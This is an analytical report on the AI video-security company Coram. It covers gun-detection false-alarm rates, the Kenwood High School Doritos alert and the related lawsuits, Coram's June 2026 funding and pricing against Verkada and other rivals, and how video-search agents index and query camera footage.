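Catching every gun would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, each camera could give only one false alarm in about 5,600 years. The reviewer in the last row raises the share far more than catching every gun would, but slightly increases the chance of missing the one real gun.

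The detector can still be useful. If a safety officer only has to glance at a clip every ten days, the school gets a 90% chance of early warning for very little work. If every alert locks the doors and calls the police, the school gets 36 armed responses a year to objects such as umbrellas and hairdryers. After hundreds of false alarms, staff may also start to assume that every alert is false and respond slowly to a real one.

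The public school system in Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced Omnilert's system in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024, connected to more than 7,000 cameras. At the assumed rate, 7,000 cameras would produce seven false alarms a day, or about 2,550 a year. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The assumed rate is therefore at least plausible.

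The inspector general also found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Together, the two percentages mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags called for police, which is close to the invented example partly by luck. A police call does not prove there was a gun. "Fewer than 1% required police" also does not mean the software was wrong 99% of the time, because some of the alerts that needed no police involved replica weapons, which it is reasonable for the software to flag.

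### Kenwood High School

One of those alerts became national news. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, eating crisps while they waited for a ride home. Omnilert's software flagged something in Allen's hand as a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times:

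| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The account of what happened next comes mainly from the students' lawsuit. According to Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no weapon.

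The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that it had found a gun. Such a score mostly reflects how closely a picture resembles the guns in the training images. It usually makes little allowance for how rarely anyone carries a gun at a school, so an alert can score 90% and still belong to a group of alerts in which only one in 2,000 is real.

Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the picture, and the district's safety staff correctly canceled the alert within two minutes. The principal, who under district rules received alerts only for awareness, then unknowingly undid the cancellation. She had opened the video from a text message and paused it to enlarge the image, and the inspector general noted that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

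The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. These procedural changes address what went wrong that evening better than a more accurate detector would. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained administrators and police.

Those first two minutes matter to Coram customers because, in a school that had linked Coram's alert to a lockdown and an automatic 911 call, the call could have gone out before the safety staff opened the video. Coram's cloud models might have rejected the image, but no published test shows how often they reject such images.

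Accounts differ on why the software detected a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip or pocket. Under either explanation, several frames in a row could easily have shown the same thing.

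The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it detects objects and does not use race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because software that never uses race as an input can still make more mistakes about people with dark skin, for example if a hand and a dark object blend together in poor light. Checking for this would require counting the errors for different groups, and The Baltimore Banner mentions no such count. Allen and his three friends are Black. His grandfather still suspects bias and asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students.

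The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a summary by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using this or any comparable system until they have proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. No court has yet tested the allegations.

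Omnilert said after the incident that the process had worked as intended. If the process is meant to send doubtful images to people who then decide, that fairly describes the first two minutes but not the next seventeen. The company was more conciliatory about the lawsuit, saying it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

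*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) treats the case as a test of what vendors owe the people their software flags. Omnilert can argue that the district cancelled the alert and that district staff then ignored the cancellation. The students can answer that Omnilert's reviewers should have stopped the picture earlier, and that its text messages made the cancellation easy to miss. A ruling on either point would matter to Coram, which offers to eliminate false alarms and has no reviewers who could share the blame.

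### A missed gun and a clarinet

Omnilert faces another lawsuit over a gun its software did not detect. In January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, then himself. The school had Omnilert's system. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system, alleging that the software was running and failed to identify the handgun before the first shot. After the shooting, Omnilert said the gun had not been visible to the cameras.

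If Omnilert is right, even better AI could not have detected the gun. But the lawsuit also claims that the company failed to explain clearly how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and a clear view of the weapon. Coram explains these limits mostly in its help pages, which a school board choosing a system is less likely to read than the sales pages.

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida locked down after ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun and the company's human reviewers forwarded the alert. ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying the student had held the clarinet like a rifle. Reviewers will tend to forward doubtful images because missing a real gun could lead to deaths, which is far worse than a frightening but unnecessary lockdown. The table assumes that reviewers reject 99% of false alarms, which may be too high.

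In *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026), the school safety consultant Kenneth Trump points out that schools face the same trade-off when they adjust a system's sensitivity. His comments cover walk-through scanners as well as cameras. The scanners also raise false alarms on spiral notebooks, water bottles and instrument cases.

AI detectors have had successes too. Julian Jones, the county councilman who asked for a review after Kenwood, said the school district and police had shown him cases where Omnilert's system helped prevent "bad outcomes", though he gave no details or numbers. Blad reports that in March 2026 police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after an AI detector found a loaded handgun in his backpack. An ordinary camera can't see into a backpack, so the detector was almost certainly a scanner, and the arrest is not evidence that the kind of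 detection Coram sells works. No federal agency tracks the use of AI detection systems, so there is no national record of how many guns they have found or missed.

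## June 2026: the $35 million round and Coram's competitors

Coram's Series B was two and a half times the size of its Series A 17 months earlier. Ansa Capital, a new investor, co-led it with Battery Ventures, which had led the Series A. UP.Partners, 8VC and Mosaic Ventures also invested. The round brought Coram's total funding to $66 million, and the company declined to share its valuation, according to Business Insider.

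If the investors bought between a tenth and a fifth of Coram, which would be ordinary for a round like this, their $35 million valued the company at between $175 million and $350 million. The actual valuation could lie outside that range. The Next Web wrote that Coram had "$66m in the bank", but that is the total investors have put in since the company started, and Coram has had to pay for staff and equipment since then.

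### Why the investors bought

Allan Jean-Baptiste, a co-founder of Ansa, called physical security "one of the largest industries yet to be transformed by modern AI". He took Coram's growth as a sign that organisations want more than cameras and monitoring tools. In the press release, which CIO Influence republished, Marcus Ryu of Battery said Coram's AI builds on "first-party data", presumably the customer's own video and records, and can do far more than traditional systems. But an old recorder holds much the same video, so any advantage has to come from the software.

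Both men sit on Coram's board, and their funds own shares that gain value if customers and later investors agree with them. Their investment is better evidence than their praise, because they presumably studied Coram's accounts before investing. Ansa's decision is slightly stronger evidence than Battery's, since Battery already had a stake to protect. But investors mainly care whether a product sells, and a gun detector can sell well to schools before anyone outside the company has tested it.

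The timing also helped. Business Insider, citing the data company PitchBook, reports that venture funds put about $4 billion into robotics and "physical AI" in 2019, $26 billion in 2025, and more than $23 billion in roughly the first half of 2026. Physical AI is a loose label for AI that acts in the real world, and Coram's software fits the label less well than a robot does. Jain told Business Insider that the software would one day work with robot dogs and perhaps humanoids to guard buildings. When investors are this keen on a whole category, a company's success in raising money is weaker evidence about the company itself.

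### Growth from an unknown base

Coram's revenue quadrupled and its customer base tripled between the two rounds, according to the press release, so the average customer pays about a third more than before. If growth was steady over those 17 months, revenue multiplied by about 2.7 each year and the number of customers by about 2.2.

Coram could have reached that result in different ways. Suppose it had 100 customers paying $10,000 each, for a total of $1 million, and now has 300 customers paying a total of $4 million. If the first 100 still pay $10,000 each, the 200 new customers pay $15,000 each, and Coram is winning bigger customers. If the first 100 have doubled their spending by adding doors, panic buttons and gun detection, the new customers pay only $10,000 each. That would be the better sign for Coram, because existing customers bought more after using the product. Higher prices could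 also explain part of the rise. Coram's announcement doesn't include a renewal rate, which would help distinguish these cases.

The bigger problem is that Coram doesn't give its starting revenue. A fourfold rise could take a company from $500,000 to $2 million or from $5 million to $20 million, and the first is much easier. Coram also doesn't define "revenue". If a school pays for ten years in advance, Coram receives all the cash that year, but under normal accounting most of it counts as revenue in later years.

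Coram also says that more than 1,500 sites in the US and Canada use its products. It has fewer customers than that because some have several sites. Lakepointe Church in Dallas has eight campuses, and the Nevada schools whose director praised the gun alert have seven. If the average customer had three sites, Coram would have about 500 customers. A site can also range from a small shop to a hospital, so the number of cameras would be more informative.

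### Spending it on salespeople

According to the press release, demand is outpacing Coram's team, and the company will use the round to significantly expand its sales capacity while continuing to invest in AI and customer support. Coram hasn't published how it will divide the money. Jain wrote that the company is hiring sales leaders and account executives who enjoy everything "from cold calling to closing", and especially likes people with athletic backgrounds. Coram's engineers also build AI tools for the sales team.

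Jain wants to connect cameras, doors, alarms and sensors in what he calls an operating system for the physical world. The Next Web noted that many startups are using similar language about other industries.

Spending heavily on sales makes sense for Coram because its customers include school districts, churches and small manufacturers, which mostly buy one at a time. Public bodies often have to collect competing bids as well. In February 2026, Coram (2026) announced that it had won a contract from the Educational Cooperative Purchasing Alliance that is open to Indiana's schools, government facilities and non-profits. The alliance runs the competition, and the others can then buy on the agreed terms. This removes some of the work of buying from Coram, but the company still has to persuade each customer.

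### What customers pay for

Coram's customers buy the appliance once and pay a licence fee for each camera, for a term of one, three, five or ten years. The price depends on the number of locations, the type of camera and the days of storage, and Coram quotes it only on request. The licence includes the online dashboard for any number of users, software updates and round-the-clock online support. Gun detection and emergency management cost extra.

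Customers without IP cameras get five-megapixel ones free with the subscription. If they don't renew, they can keep the cameras and any appliance they bought. The cameras should work with another company's recorder, but the appliance is presumably not much use without the dashboard, which comes with the licence.

The appliance isn't always a separate purchase either. Undated sales slides that Coram prepared for a school offer 270 free cameras, free server hardware and 20 free gun-detection licences, which would cover only 7% of the new cameras.

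Coram has to recover the cost of its free hardware through licence fees. If customers pay those fees yearly, Coram spends more on each new school at first than it takes in, so the faster it grows, the more cash it needs. That may be one reason it wanted another $35 million even though its revenue was growing fast.

### Half the cost of Verkada?

Verkada, the largest of the newer camera companies, is the rival Coram attacks most directly. Coram's advertisement *A Better Security Camera System at Half the Cost* promises the saving in its title but gives no prices. A second advertisement, *Tired of Verkada's Price Hikes and Hardware Lock-In?*, claims only "up to 30% lower total cost", which is less than the 50% saving promised in the first.

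A real set of bids gives a better idea. In January 2024, Ogden Preparatory Academy, a public charter school in Utah, was looking for more cameras. Ogden Preparatory Academy's *Procurement Comparison Form* lists these offers, to which the table adds the cost per year:

| Offer | Total | Years | Cost per year | What happens to the old cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coram | $78,120 | 3 | $26,040 | They can stay, and new ones are free |
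| Verkada, short contract | $281,603 | 5 | $56,321 | Verkada cameras replace them |
| Verkada, long contract | $403,344 | 10 | $40,334 | Verkada cameras replace them |
| 801 Technology | $61,410 | not given | – | They stay on the existing Axis system |
| Bluum | $59,811 | not given | – | They stay on the existing Axis system |

Per year, Coram would have cost 46% as much as Verkada's five-year offer and 65% as much as its ten-year offer, so "half the cost" was roughly right only for the five-year offer. However, the Verkada offers included new cameras for the whole campus, and the school could have recovered some of the money by selling its old equipment. In Coram's price, the amounts for the three buildings add up to only $43,160, and the other $34,960 is unexplained.

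Ogden's reviewer preferred 801 Technology to both companies. It is a local installer that would extend the existing Axis system, respond quickly when something broke and spare the staff from learning new software. Bluum was slightly cheaper but had been slow to respond in the past. The reviewer acknowledged that AI makes searching faster but apparently didn't think that was worth the extra money. For a school whose cameras and recorder still work, the cheapest alternative to Verkada may be to keep the existing system and add a few cameras.

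The Ogden bid also gives a very rough estimate of Coram's revenue. It works out to $8,680 a year for each of the three buildings. If all 1,500 sites paid that much, Coram's revenue would be about $13 million a year. Because this estimate relies on one old bid, the true figure could easily be half or double that.

"Half" also depends on which Verkada price Coram means. In a larger quotation from November 2025, the reseller Riverside Technologies offered Verkada equipment to the Chico Unified School District in California. Riverside Technologies' *Large Verkada Solution Option 1* (2025) gives a list price of $3.82 million and a quoted price of $1.88 million before tax. The quoted price is 49% of the list price, so a competitor charging half of Verkada's list price would not have saved the district any money.

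Verkada's licence prices show a similar gap. AWS Marketplace lists a one-year *Verkada Enterprise Cloud Command License* for up to 1,000 cameras at $219,000, or $219 per camera if the customer uses all 1,000. Chico's ten-year licence for a single camera cost $1,032.64, or about $103 a year, and the reseller added six months free. Some of that difference is a discount for committing to ten years.

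Chico's quotation also shows where Coram's savings could come from. Cameras make up about $856,000 of the price, or 46%, and licences the other 54%. A district that already had suitable cameras wouldn't need to buy new ones, so even if Coram's licences cost as much as Verkada's, it would pay close to half the price, before the cost of Coram's appliances. Chico's 1,120 camera views would need at least 14 of the largest model, and probably more because a district's schools are in different places.

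So Coram's claim is plausible for owners with good cameras, but weaker for those whose cameras need replacing. A useful comparison would cover each system's total price over the same number of years, including appliances, installation and any extra licences.

G2's *Coram AI vs Verkada Comparison* lists "expensive" as the most common criticism of Verkada, with 15 mentions. Coram's customers complain most about camera problems (13 mentions) and lag (nine). Coram averages 4.9 out of 5 from 189 reviews, and Verkada averages 4.7 from 141. Coram's advertisement gives the same score for Coram but 4.2 for Verkada. The 4.2 may be old or calculated differently, but it makes the gap between the companies 0.7 points instead of 0.2.

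### Verkada's head start

Verkada started in 2016 and is far bigger than Coram. Its chief executive, Filip Kaliszan, said in an interview recorded on 12 November 2026 that it would make close to $1.3 billion in sales that year and had 34,000 customers (Dina, 2026, *Filip Kaliszan says Verkada will do close to $1.3bn in sales*). That is about $38,000 per customer, and about $35 million every ten days, which is as much as Coram raised in its Series B.

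Verkada's latest known valuation is $5.8 billion, from December 2025. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada Hits $5.8B Valuation With CapitalG Investment* (2025) says this was $1.3 billion more than in February 2025. CapitalG, a fund belonging to Google's parent company, Alphabet, led the investment, which was $100 million according to a CNBC report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Security device startup Verkada raises funding at $5.8B valuation* (2025). Customers kept buying despite a serious breach of Verkada's cameras in 2021.

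Verkada's cameras store video on the camera and in the cloud, so they need no recorder. "Lock-in" is a little too strong, because Verkada also sells a box called Command Connector that connects other makers' cameras to its software.

Coram's advertisement describes Verkada as "appliance-based," with hardware at every site, and Coram as needing fewer appliances. That description fits only customers who use the Verkada box. For customers who use Verkada's own cameras, the opposite is true, because Coram, not Verkada, puts a recorder in the building.

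Kaliszan's main example of what AI adds is the ability to speak to people on camera. When a camera spots someone climbing a factory fence, the system can play a computer-generated warning over a loudspeaker, starting politely and ending by telling the intruder that the police are coming. It can also tell a factory worker to put on a hard hat. Deep Investigation, by contrast, examines past events, so it can explain a theft but not prevent it. Spoken warnings can prevent thefts, but mistakes are also more public, such as a loudspeaker warning aimed at an employee who forgot a badge.

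Kaliszan said the software now misses fewer people than a human would, though not in every case, and acknowledged that it sometimes confuses fighting with hugging. Customers have reason to ask about that confusion, because Jain suggested that a school could use Coram to find every fight on campus in the past month. A list that included hugs would mislead the school about how its pupils behave.

### Rivals with the same idea

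Coram presents its use of existing cameras and on-site AI as major advantages over Verkada, but at least three other companies offer both. Spot AI connects cameras to an on-site recorder, according to *Coram AI review 2026* (Lee, 2026), which Spot AI published. Lumana's *Core 1U* describes a server that has an NVIDIA chip and handles up to 64 cameras. *Solink raises more than $100M to pull business data from security cameras* (Riley, 2026) reports that Solink, a Canadian company that began selling cloud video surveillance in 2009, runs AI agents on devices at the customer's site. RTSP, which appears in the table, is a common way to send video over a network.

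| Company | Where the AI runs | Which cameras work | What the company promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coram | On-site appliance, with gun alerts checked in the cloud | Any IP camera | An agent that investigates incidents and writes reports |
| Spot AI | On-site recorder and cloud | ONVIF, RTSP and older analogue cameras | More than 15 ready-made agents, spoken warnings, strobes and horns |
| Lumana | On-site server | Any RTSP camera | Full analysis on all 64 cameras |
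| Solink | Agents on on-site devices | No Solink cameras needed | Agents for perimeter security and theft |
| Verkada | Mainly inside its own cameras | Its own, or others through an extra box | Spoken warnings that escalate |

Lumana's server looks very similar to Coram's CP-X-1, including the spare power supplies and the choice of storage periods. But Lumana's *Pricing tailored to your organization* describes a yearly licence that includes every feature, while Coram sells gun detection per camera. So even if Coram's basic price is low, the total may not be low for a school that wants gun detection everywhere.

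Spot AI charges by the number of camera feeds, the days of storage and the length of the contract, and gives away cameras, much as Coram does. The offers are so similar that a buyer will have trouble choosing between them from the brochures alone.

Business Insider also lists Avigilon and Eagle Eye Networks as competitors. Avigilon belongs to Motorola Solutions, which sells radios and emergency call software to police forces and so already knows many of the public bodies Coram wants as customers. Eagle Eye and the access control company Brivo have their own agent, Eeva. Ambient.ai is moving in the same direction. In *Security Will Be Agentic*, Lasky (2026) reports that Ambient.ai's co-founder Vikesh Khanna described the change from sending alerts to assessing threats in context. The Next Web's remark that established companies "largely sell cameras and dashboards, not autonomy" therefore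 looks out of date.

### A rival's review of Coram

Lee's review gives Coram 3.3 out of 5 and, unsurprisingly, suggests Spot AI as the alternative. The review is still useful because it gives the documented fact behind each score, which readers can check.

Several of the criticisms are weak. Lee writes that Coram doesn't specify where full-resolution video is kept or for how long, but Coram's help pages give both. Lee also found no security certification, although Coram's "half the cost" page lists SOC 2 Type II, an outside audit of how a company protects data. Lee gave deterrence the lowest score, two out of five, because Lee found no mention of speakers, strobes or horns. Coram's sales slides list Tannoy speakers as a feature but don't explain what the AI can do with them. Lee had read mainly Coram's product pages and posts, and says that a lack of information about a feature doesn't prove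 Coram lacks it.

Lee's praise is more convincing, since Spot AI gains nothing from it. Lee gives Coram four out of five for working with existing cameras. Coram can record and analyse video from cameras that support only RTSP, and Lee credits it with admitting that whether a guard can turn or zoom them through Coram depends on the manufacturer. Lee also gives four out of five for the range of things Coram detects, including falls, missing protective equipment and delays at loading docks, but that score doesn't measure how well the detectors work.

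Lee's best suggestion is to run both systems at the same site for a week and stage an incident, such as someone entering a restricted area after hours. One staged incident could expose a miss, but it can't establish that a system is reliable. A system that catches 70% of such intrusions has a 70% chance of passing one test, but less than a 3% chance of passing ten independent tests in a row.

### Solink's $100 million and the rest of 2026

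On 29 October 2026, Solink announced that it had raised more than $100 million, about three times Coram's Series B. Riley reports that the private equity firm Vertu Capital led the round and Goldman Sachs invested again, bringing Solink's total funding to more than $198 million. Like Coram, Solink did not disclose its valuation.

Solink reports about 500,000 cameras at more than 35,000 customer locations in 65 countries, or around 14 cameras per location. It has 23 times as many locations as Coram reported in June but only three times as much funding, which works out to less than $6,000 per site for Solink and about $44,000 for Coram. Coram's investors have therefore already paid for a lot of growth that hasn't happened yet. This doesn't show that Coram wastes money, since Solink has had many more years to grow and its sites may be smaller.

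Coram and Solink compete for only some of their customers. Solink sells mainly to retailers, restaurants and warehouses, and it markets its AI partly as a way to find business data in video. Coram has done particularly well with school districts. But Coram also wants warehouse customers, and Solink began adding agents in February 2026, four months before Coram announced its Series B. In March, Solink also added vision-language models to its product for security control rooms, to remove false alarms before an operator sees them.

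On 1 July 2026, less than three weeks after Coram's announcement, Verkada (2026) announced a collaboration with NVIDIA to speed up its AI development. Coram has long used its NVIDIA chips as an argument against Verkada, and that argument will weaken if the collaboration gives Verkada's customers more computing power.

Coram's *August 2026 Product Updates* (2026), dated 31 August, announced new features, bug fixes and documentation. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced another funding round or a new valuation since June, and it has not added a revenue total to its June growth figures.

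## June 2026: how the Deep Investigation agent works

Deep Investigation is a mode of Coram Assistant, a chat tool. According to Coram's *Product Release Notes* (2026) for January, the new assistant let users type or speak questions about cameras, alerts, people and door events. The May edition introduced Deep Investigation, a few weeks before the funding announcement. Business Insider wrote in June that Coram was still rolling out Deep Investigation.

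### What Coram has disclosed

Jain says the agent uses months of video, door records, visitor activity and "operational data" from hundreds of cameras and several sites. He doesn't define "operational data". On its product page, *Deep Investigation*, Coram promises a timeline across cameras and doors, and a report with evidence that the user can share.

Coram's *AI Video Search for Security Cameras* distinguishes lookups from research. A lookup, such as finding a man in a brown coat, returns clips in seconds. Research questions go to the Deep Investigation agent, which returns an answer, often with a number. Users can schedule questions they ask every day. Every video subscription includes Deep Investigation, and customers can also reach it through ChatGPT or Claude, according to Business Insider.

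Coram's sample questions differ a lot in difficulty. "Did anyone loiter in the stairwells during dismissal last Friday?" involves a few cameras and perhaps half an hour of video. To find out how long a fire drill took, the agent needs the moment the last student left, so missing that student makes the answer wrong. "How many customers sampled product and left without buying?" is much harder because the agent has to follow each customer from the samples to the exit, usually across several cameras, and confirm that they never paid.

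Jain's best customer story doesn't show how well the agent handles any of these. Hershey's Ice Cream used to throw away whole batches when a metal detector went off, and now finds the moment of risk in minutes. But the alert already gives a time to start from, so a guard with an ordinary recorder could do much of that work. The ice cream company's IT director also credits Coram's AI in general and doesn't mention Deep Investigation.

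Coram hasn't named the models behind the agent, described its index, said how many clips a model watches before the agent answers, or published an error rate. The explanation below is therefore based on designs that researchers and other companies have published, and Coram's agent may work differently.

### 259 million frames

Jain's example of a month of school fights involves more than a list. As he described it to Business Insider, Coram would also look for patterns, cut clips in which the students' faces are blurred, and write a report. For a school with 100 cameras, the amount of video is

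100 cameras × 24 hours × 30 days = 72,000 hours

72,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 259,200,000 frames, at one frame per second

A vision-language model can't take in that much video at once. *Empowering Agentic Video Analytics Systems with Video Language Models* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives 768 frames as the limit for one such model. The school's month of video would make 337,500 batches of that size. Newer models accept more frames, but the computing still costs money. At the best captioning speed in NVIDIA's tests, one GPU would need 25 days to process the month, so an answer in ten minutes would take 3,600 GPUs. Sapunov (2026), who runs the software consultancy Fora Soft, assumes a price of $0.0005 per image in a similar calculation. At that price, the question about fights would cost about $130,000. If the principal then asked about vandalism, a model that had looked only for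 fights would have to process the whole month again.

Nearly all of the video is irrelevant to any one question. Yan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and kept removing frames to find the smallest set that still produced the right answer. For videos averaging 40 minutes, the model needed about 82 frames out of 67,000, or 0.1%. Answering a question about every fight requires some frames from each one, but those are still a tiny part of the month's video. The hard part is finding them without watching the rest.

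### Building the index

The usual solution is to process the video once, while the cameras record, and store the results in an index. Fora Soft describes three layers. The first contains detections and tracks, which are records of the people and objects that appeared and how they moved. The second contains embeddings, the lists of numbers that Discover-style searches compare. The third contains short descriptions written by a vision-language model. The model needs more computation than the first two layers, so it runs only on segments they flag as interesting.

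If a fight broke out in a corridor, the first layer might record that two people stood within arm's length of each other at 12:14. The second would place the clip close to the phrase "people fighting". The third might add that two students shoved each other while others gathered around.

Even the less demanding layers take a lot of computing. In NVIDIA's *Search Performance*, the faster of two set-ups indexed an hour of video in 41.8 seconds. That set-up would need 70 minutes to index the 100 hours of video that a hundred cameras record every hour, so it would slowly fall behind.

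Written descriptions take far more computing power to produce. In Yan and colleagues' system, a small vision-language model describes the video in pieces of about three seconds. The software merges neighbouring pieces whose descriptions mean the same thing, then links the people and objects that appear in more than one event. The system processed a little over five frames per second on a computer with two high-end gaming GPUs. A hundred cameras at one frame per second would need about 20 such computers. Coram's appliance has much less computing power than that, so its index is most likely mainly detections and embeddings, with written descriptions for few clips or none.

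An index also loses information. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video AI, warns that fixed-length clips can split an event. If the first shove falls at the end of one clip and the first punch at the start of the next, neither clip may look much like a fight. *Visual Agentic Memory* (2026) proposes storing the moments when the picture changes noticeably and grouping them into events. Its agent can go back to the original frames before answering.

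The index has to last as long as the video. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Search Workflow*, the software deletes embeddings after 48 hours by default, while the recordings remain. An agent with that setting couldn't find a fight from three weeks ago, even if the school still had the video. Jain's promise of "months" therefore depends on how long Coram keeps its index, which Coram doesn't specify.

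### From the question to a plan

When the principal asks about fights, the agent first splits the request into smaller tasks. It has to decide which dates and cameras to cover, what counts as a fight, and which phrases to search for, such as "two people punching each other", "students shoving" and "crowd around someone on the floor".

Some of these decisions can change the answer without the principal noticing. If the agent searches only ten hours a day on 21 school days, it cuts the video from 72,000 hours to 21,000, but it misses any fight after Friday night's basketball game. A good report would list the hours searched so that the principal could ask for the rest.

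The agent carries out its plan with tools such as a clip search or a door-record lookup. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes an agent that reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Coram may use MCP for its ChatGPT and Claude connections, but it hasn't confirmed this. Another camera program, Agent DVR, openly uses MCP. iSpy's *Works with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini* explains that the chatbot requests the frames it needs and looks at them itself. Coram says it never sends video to an outside language model, so its connection presumably works differently.

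*Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (Jäckl, Vopálková et al., 2026) describes an agent built for a contest in which experts race to find scenes in large video collections. A planner chooses each search. A second agent, the browser, looks at the images that come back and checks the scene around any promising one. Both write to a shared memory, so the planner can avoid repeating a search that failed. In nearly half of the successful searches for a scene described in words, the right scene was outside the top 100 results of the first query, so a person who typed one phrase and looked only at the first page would have missed it.

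The way a tool ranks clips can also matter more than the wording of the question. Suppose the principal asks about a fight involving a student in a red hoodie. NVIDIA's search first ranks clips by action, then reorders them by appearance:

score = 1 ÷ (action rank + 60) + 0.5 × appearance score

If the appearance score runs from 0 to 1, it far outweighs the action rank. The best match for "fighting", with an appearance score of 0.6, gets 0.016 + 0.30 = 0.316. The 50th-best match, with an appearance score of 0.7, gets 0.009 + 0.35 = 0.359 and ranks higher. The top result may then be a boy in a red hoodie who isn't fighting. Developers can change the weights, but a school would have trouble noticing the need to.

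NVIDIA's own demonstration contains a subtler mistake of this kind. *Transform Video Into Instantly Searchable, Actionable Intelligence with AI Agents and Skills* describes a user asking an agent to find every worker climbing a ladder in three ten-minute warehouse videos and verify that they are wearing a hard hat and safety vest. NVIDIA writes that the agent searched for workers on ladders who were wearing both. A worker without a hard hat matches that search less well, but is the person a safety manager needs to find. The agent should have searched for everyone on a ladder and then checked their clothing. NVIDIA says the report covered all ladder use, which may be true of three short videos, but over a month of footage the search could easily miss workers without hard hats.

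### Watching the candidates

A vision-language model then checks the agent's list of clips that might show fights. NVIDIA's version splits the query into criteria, such as "two or more people" and "hitting or pushing", and the model marks each one true or false. The software confirms a clip only if every criterion is true. If the result is wrong, a guard can see which criterion the model got wrong.

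By default, NVIDIA's software checks only the five best matches and passes the rest along. That is reasonable when someone wants one particular clip, but if the school's search returned 600 candidates, 595 would reach the report unchecked.

Jäckl and colleagues gave their agent three ways to answer a question about a video. It can start with the most relevant scenes and stop when it has enough evidence, go through the scenes in order until it finds the answer, or inspect every scene. They recommend the last for counting, but note that it is expensive. A request for every fight is a counting question, but inspecting every scene from 100 cameras is impractical. Instead, an agent has to check all the plausible candidates and decide when more searching isn't worthwhile. Any fight missing from the candidates won't appear in the report.

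NVIDIA's timings suggest that Jain's "minutes" is realistic on powerful hardware. With one user, looking up embeddings took less than 0.04 seconds on average, and checking up to five clips took about 1.6 seconds. At that rate, checking 600 clips would take a little over three minutes. The test covered only 17 short videos, so the lookup would take longer at a school, but checking would still take most of the time. In NVIDIA's earlier tests, compact machines handled roughly a tenth to a twentieth as many cameras as large GPUs. Checking 600 clips on a compact machine would therefore take 30 to 60 minutes. Coram could shorten that by using a lighter model or checking fewer clips, but either could make the answer worse.

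Some designs save time by watching fewer clips. The agent in *VMSA* (2026) searches written captions first and inspects the video only when the captions leave a question open. This works well when the captions are vague, but the agent may never check a caption that is clear but wrong. Sapunov describes an agent that remembers past false alarms. In his example, it finds 14 possible intruders at a loading bay and gives less weight to six because headlights often cause false alarms on that camera after 11 p.m. The vision-language model then looks only at the other eight. A guard would also learn to ignore the headlights, but relying on past false alarms could make the agent miss an intruder who walks through them.

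### Twelve fights, not 90

If the index uses ten-second clips, a 50-second fight filmed by two cameras fills at least ten of them. The agent has to merge those clips into one incident before it counts anything. In the following example, the first two rows are calculated and the rest are invented.

| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| A month of video from 100 cameras | 72,000 hours |
| Ten-second clips in the index | 25,920,000 |
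| Candidates from the search | 600 |
| Clips the vision-language model confirms | 90 |
| Separate fights after merging | 12 |

The search keeps only one clip in 43,200, which makes the rest of the work practical. Without the last step, the report would count 90 fights instead of 12.

A simple rule would merge clips from the same or neighbouring cameras when they are less than a minute apart. If two pairs of students fight in the same corridor 40 seconds apart, the rule counts one fight. If one pair stops, walks outside and starts again five minutes later, the rule counts two. People might disagree about whether the second case is one fight or two, so the report should give its rule along with the total.

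Merging also helps with following people. *ForeSea* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), a design from the chip company Qualcomm, stores each clip of a person with the camera's identity, the time and the person's position in the picture. A guard can search with a photo and a question together, such as "When did this person join the fight?" A video model then analyzes the best clips, with a box drawn around each person to mark whom to watch.

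Matching by appearance alone can link the wrong people, especially in school uniform. *ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a map of which cameras people walk between and how long the walk takes. It uses recorded movements to build one map for 16 cameras at a factory and another for 16 at a university. Its agent rules out anyone who would have reached the second camera before leaving the first, or who took longer than the slowest walk on record. The first rule is safe if the cameras' clocks agree, but the second would wrongly rule out a student who hid in a toilet for ten minutes on the way.

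Kim and colleagues had data in which people were already labelled across cameras, which a school wouldn't have. A school could instead estimate walking times from its floor plan. Door records can also help if their clock matches the cameras'. If a camera's clock is 40 seconds slow and students are streaming through a door, an agent that only matches times will link the suspect to somebody else's badge.

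### Blurred faces and Tuesday fights

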